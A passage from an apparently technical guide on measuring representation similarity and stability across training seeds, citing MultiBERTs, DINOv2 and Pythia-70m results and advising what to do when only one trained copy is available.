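Two copies are enough for every measure in this section except the uncertainty over seeds. A pair gives only one CKA value, and an interval from resampled inputs would describe only that pair. A tester can still show that the two copies differ on a task. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 readouts on each of two MultiBERTs and found bias correlations of 0.37 and 0.57, a difference too large to attribute to the readouts or the test examples (*p* = 0.009). Finding no difference is less informative, because if one copy in five fails at a task, two random copies will both work 64% of the time.

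Cross-seed similarity cannot be measured with only one trained copy of a network, and checks on a single copy measure something else. For example, the score in *Geometric Stability* depends on the coordinates used to represent the features. Rotating one representation onto its own principal components lowered the score from 0.903 to nearly 0, while CKA with the original stayed at 1. A new seed can also rotate the features, so the score cannot replace a second training run. The image encoder DINOv2 scored in the bottom quarter of 170 models on five of six datasets, yet its features transferred well to new tasks.

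Snapshots from one training run don't replace a second seed. McCann compared an early and a final snapshot of one copy of Pythia-70m and found that the rotation between them was only about half as far from the identity (no rotation) as the rotation between seeds.

If only one copy is available, the most useful step is to test it on the intended task with several labelled samples and a second test set from different conditions. If the architecture resembles BERT or Pythia, the public multi-seed sets can also give a rough idea of how much the result might vary. The user should then describe the result as a property of that copy and say that its stability across seeds is unknown.
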